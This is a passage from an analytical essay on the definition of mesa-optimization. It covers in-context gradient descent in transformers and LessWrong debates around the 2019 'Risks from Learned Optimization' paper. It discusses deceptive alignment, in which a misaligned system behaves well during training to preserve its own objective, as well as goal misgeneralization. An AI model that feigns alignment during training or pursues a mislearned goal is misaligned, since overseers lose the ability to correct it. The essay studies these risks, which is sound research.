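This repair means giving up parity, because it rejects the argument's first premise and uses a different test for each of the two terms. SGD would be a base optimizer because of its position, which a gradient step inside a transformer doesn't share. The repair also means giving up the view that meta-, base and mesa-optimizers are one kind of thing on three levels.

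| Repair | SGD | Transformer running in-context gradient descent | Network that SGD trained to run a tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop search, require an objective | Optimizer | Mesa-optimizer, if a built-in loss counts as an objective | Mesa-optimizer |
| Keep search, exclude SGD | Not an optimizer | Not a mesa-optimizer | Not a mesa-optimizer, because it has no base optimizer |
| Treat "base optimizer" as a role | Base optimizer | Not a mesa-optimizer | Mesa-optimizer |

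For someone who reads "search" strictly, the role seems the simplest repair. It changes one term, keeps the search test where Hubinger and colleagues needed it, and gives the intended answer about the network that runs a tree search. But it is a good repair only if search was worth requiring.

### Why the 2019 paper required search

Hubinger and colleagues use search as a stand-in for a coherent objective. They explain in a footnote that their ultimate worry is "optimization in the direction of some coherent but unsafe objective", and that they assume a system that searches has enough structure to make a coherent objective likely. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

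"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a further criterion for mesa-optimization because behaviour alone is too permissive. The paper defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective it appears to optimize, and points out that even a bottle cap has an uninformative one, namely behaving like a bottle cap. If a system chooses its outputs by scoring them, its behavioural objective is more likely to be informative, and its scoring function should continue to guide it in unfamiliar situations.

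Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, argued in the comments on *Selection vs Control* that selectors should cope better than controllers with unfamiliar inputs. The argument was tentative because a system might behave coherently across a very wide range of situations without selecting anything. Since the harm comes from behaviour, Mikulik would have liked a purely behavioural definition, but the co-authors hadn't found one. There was also a practical reason not to count controllers as optimizers. In reinforcement learning, every trained network acts as a controller, taking in observations and choosing actions, so the broader definition would make it hard to talk about a trained agent that wasn't an optimizer.

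The attention layer provides a test case for Mikulik's argument. With the two-example problem and a learning rate of 0.1, the layer's step moves w from 0 to 0.5, toward the correct value of 2. If every number in the prompt is ten times larger, so that 10 goes with 20 and 20 goes with 40, the correct weight is still 2, and a grid search over whole numbers from 0 to 5 would still find it. But the gradient at w = 0 is now −500, so the layer's step moves w to 50, and the loss rises from 500 to 288,000. The layer stops working on a very different input, as Mikulik feared a controller would.

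SGD with a fixed learning rate would make the same mistake, so this doesn't distinguish the two levels. It suggests that plain gradient descent, wherever it runs, lacks the robustness that search was supposed to provide. Developers could choose a smaller SGD learning rate for the larger numbers, but no one makes that adjustment for the gradient descent inside the transformer.

Demski agreed that a controller without any internal selection seemed more likely to become incoherent in new situations, but thought there might be exceptions. A network could resemble the guided missile, with a model of the world and an objective represented in it, and act by formula. Such a network might be simple enough for training to find. It would also spend little computing power on its decisions, so a safety method that worked by limiting the computation available for search wouldn't catch it. (Demski added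 that nobody has such a method.)

Mikulik doubted that formulas could handle tasks much harder than flying a missile to a target. A missile that also had to pick its target and evade countermeasures would probably need to search. But Mikulik noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without search built into their designs. They might have learned to search internally, though Mikulik doubted it. Demski wasn't sure how sophisticated a system could get without search, or even how to define the terms well enough to ask.

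### Do the risks require a mesa-optimizer?

If search is neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, perhaps researchers should describe the danger without referring to search, as *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (Barnett, 2019) proposed.

Barnett's first complaint was that the definition excludes humans. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration. Evolution is the base optimizer, brains are the mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children shows how far the objectives can diverge. But Barnett thought that people usually consider three or four alternatives at most, that rules of thumb do most of the work before that, and that there is little reason to think the brain scores the alternatives with an explicit function. (Hubinger later told Mikulik that humans probably do count, but aren't central examples.)

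The second complaint was that the definition misses clear examples of the problem. Barnett described a small network trained by reinforcement learning in a maze with chests and keys, where the reward is for opening chests. Going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward in training, so the network learns to do that. It can do this without running a search, by following a wall until a key comes into sight and then moving towards it. In a maze with plenty of keys and hardly any chests, the network may competently collect keys that it has no use for.

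Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which the post credits to Hjalmar Wijk. Regardless of how a system works, the term applies when developers train it on one objective and it later does something else, with results so bad that they would rather it had failed completely.

One commenter objected that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served an explicit aim, and asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without such optimization. Barnett was still trying to think of examples, but argued that if humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, then danger doesn't require mesa-optimization. This hardly answers the commenter, who was questioning whether dangerous humans act without explicit optimization.

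Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day, Bob thinks about it for an hour a day, and Carol never does, though she would walk through an open door. Bob spends his days much more like Carol than like Alice, but a prison architect should worry about him almost as much as about Alice. By analogy, explicit optimization can be dangerous even if it doesn't account for most of a system's behaviour. This seems right, and it weakens Barnett's point that people rarely optimize explicitly.

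Mikulik was sympathetic to Barnett but separated two claims. The first is that capable AI systems are well described as optimizers, which Mikulik was happy to drop. The second is that a system's goals will in general differ from the reward that shaped it, however we end up describing goals. Mikulik considered the second the primary claim of mesa-optimization and regretted that the two had become so entangled.

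Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguished three levels of specificity:

- The system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way.
- It generalizes in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective.
- It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

For the middle case, Shah used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", treating a system as having goals when that helps to predict what it does. Hubinger mentioned it on AXRP as one of the rival approaches to defining optimization. Shah worried that readers of the 2019 paper focus on the most specific case, and wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle one. Mikulik agreed, and admitted to usually using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle case despite the official definition.

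The question of whether gradient descent is a form of search matters only for the most specific case. The regression transformers fall outside that case either way, because they have no model of the world to plan with. And if the middle case is the one to worry about, answering the question wouldn't establish whether a particular system is goal-directed.

There is still a practical reason to find out whether a network searches. One commenter on Barnett's post thought that the most worrying models probably do, and that researchers might be able to separate the search from the rest of the model, find the objective that guides it, and perhaps replace that objective. Replying to a similar point, Barnett warned that this method won't work if there is no explicit objective to find. The disagreement is about what is inside the networks, so choosing a name for them won't settle it.

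### Is fitting a prompt dangerous?

Hubinger and colleagues didn't think every mesa-optimizer would be dangerous. They were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, and about systems that take extreme actions to score as highly as possible.

A regression transformer can have a mismatch between objectives without the danger. Suppose the true rule is to double the input, but noise has changed the one example in the prompt, so that 1 goes with 2.5 instead of 2. Training scores the network on its answer to the test question, whereas the gradient descent inside it lowers the error on the example. As the network takes more steps, its estimate of the multiplier approaches 2.5, and its answer for an input of 3 approaches 7.5 instead of 6. In the vocabulary of "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), this is a gap between the base objective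 and the mesa-objective, which statisticians would call overfitting. The worst result is a wrong number, even if the network lowers the error on the example to zero.

The 2022 LessWrong discussion of these networks, which began with the post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, was largely about what follows from this. One commenter, davidad, saw strong evidence for mesa-optimizers but accepted another commenter's point that the objectives in these networks aren't consequentialist, since they ignore effects on the real world.

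But davidad thought the result still mattered to arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system behaves well during training to preserve its own objective. Sceptics can give at least two reasons for thinking this unlikely. One is that training wouldn't favour an internal optimization algorithm, because it isn't an efficient enough structure to learn. The other is that even if training did produce one, its objective would concern accurate prediction and not the state of the world. Davidad argued that the result removes only the first reason. Davidad also predicted that someone would find consequentialist mesa-optimizers in Decision Transformers, which are transformers trained to choose actions, but knew of no such finding at the time.

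This is a fair point against anyone who thought networks couldn't learn any kind of optimization procedure, but it is weaker against a more careful sceptic. The clearest results come from a single linear attention layer, which can compute little else, so they are little evidence of what training favours in a large network with many alternatives. And if gradient descent isn't search, someone who doubted that networks would learn to search has no reason to change their mind.

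The other commenter replied that most functions are safe to optimize, including the squared error on a list of numbers, and applied the same reasoning to training. If nothing in training evaluates the real-world consequences of what a model does, the commenter argued, then training probably produces something that imitates its data. Such a model can be very useful but is unlikely to be dangerous unless developers combine it with another process that does the optimizing.

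That last claim is more debatable than the point about squared error. Text written by people contains many plans, so a model that imitates it well might learn to plan too. But the rejoinder is right that we can't tell whether something is dangerous just from calling it an optimizer. We also need to know what it optimizes for, how well it does so in new situations, and whether its outputs can affect the things its objective measures.

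### If every capable system counts

If a definition of "optimizer" includes gradient descent because it doesn't require comparing options, it may include nearly everything. Alignment researchers ran into this problem in a 2020 dispute about reinforcement learners.

The dispute began with a post about work by Wang and colleagues on networks that kept improving after researchers froze their weights. The post presented this as learning algorithms emerging spontaneously inside a network, and many readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely. Shah objected that the result followed from basic theory. The networks played bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing which pays best. Any good strategy has to try the machines and then favour the best one, so training a network to do well will produce one that adapts.

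This can require very little. Suppose a player has two machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, and doesn't know which is which. A win on the left machine or a loss on the right one is evidence that the left is better, and the opposite results are equally strong evidence for the right. The best strategy is to keep a running tally of this evidence and play whichever machine is ahead, choosing at random if they are tied. This strategy remembers only one number, but it improves with experience, winning 50% of first plays, 68% of second plays and about 74% of fourth plays.

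Shah argued that "mesa-optimization" could mean two things here. The first is that the network's weights encode a search algorithm, and the experiments were almost no evidence for this because they showed only behaviour. The second is that the network learns as it runs, without changing its weights. But anything generally intelligent can learn quickly, so a generally intelligent policy trained by deep reinforcement learning would then be a mesa-optimizer by definition. Asking how likely such training is to produce mesa-optimizers would be the same as asking how likely it is to produce general intelligence, and we would learn nothing from finding that an intelligent system was a mesa-optimizer.

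Suppose, to use invented figures, that one capable system in ten is dangerous, and that a narrowly defined kind of search occurs in 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. Finding this kind of search in a system then raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to 50%. If the definition is so broad that every capable system meets it, finding search leaves the probability at 10%.

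The 2020 post's author joked about having become a "search panpsychist", but also found it hard to imagine how a related network, which quickly learned its way around new mazes, could find the exits without doing something that deserved to be called searching. Wang and colleagues had also designed an experiment to test whether their network planned ahead using a model of its environment, and reported that it seemed to. Such a test is better evidence than improvement alone, though it still measures only behaviour.

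Demski at first treated the results as significant evidence for mesa-optimization, but after Shah's criticism considered them only a small amount of evidence. Demski still found the broad idea useful if researchers treated it as a spectrum. The spectrum runs from a network that only reacts to its input, such as the ball's position in the video game Pong, to one that can learn a truly new task as it runs. A model that has only learned that rainy spells tend to last will predict the weather better after a few wet days, but it isn't far along the spectrum. Demski worried that as systems move further along it, their training data constrains their behaviour less, so they have more room to pursue the wrong goal competently.

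By this measure, the regression transformers score low, because the rule they learn from each prompt is always of the same kind and fitted in the same way. A language model that could learn an unfamiliar game from its rulebook and play it well would score much higher, whether it used gradient descent, tree search or some unnamed method.
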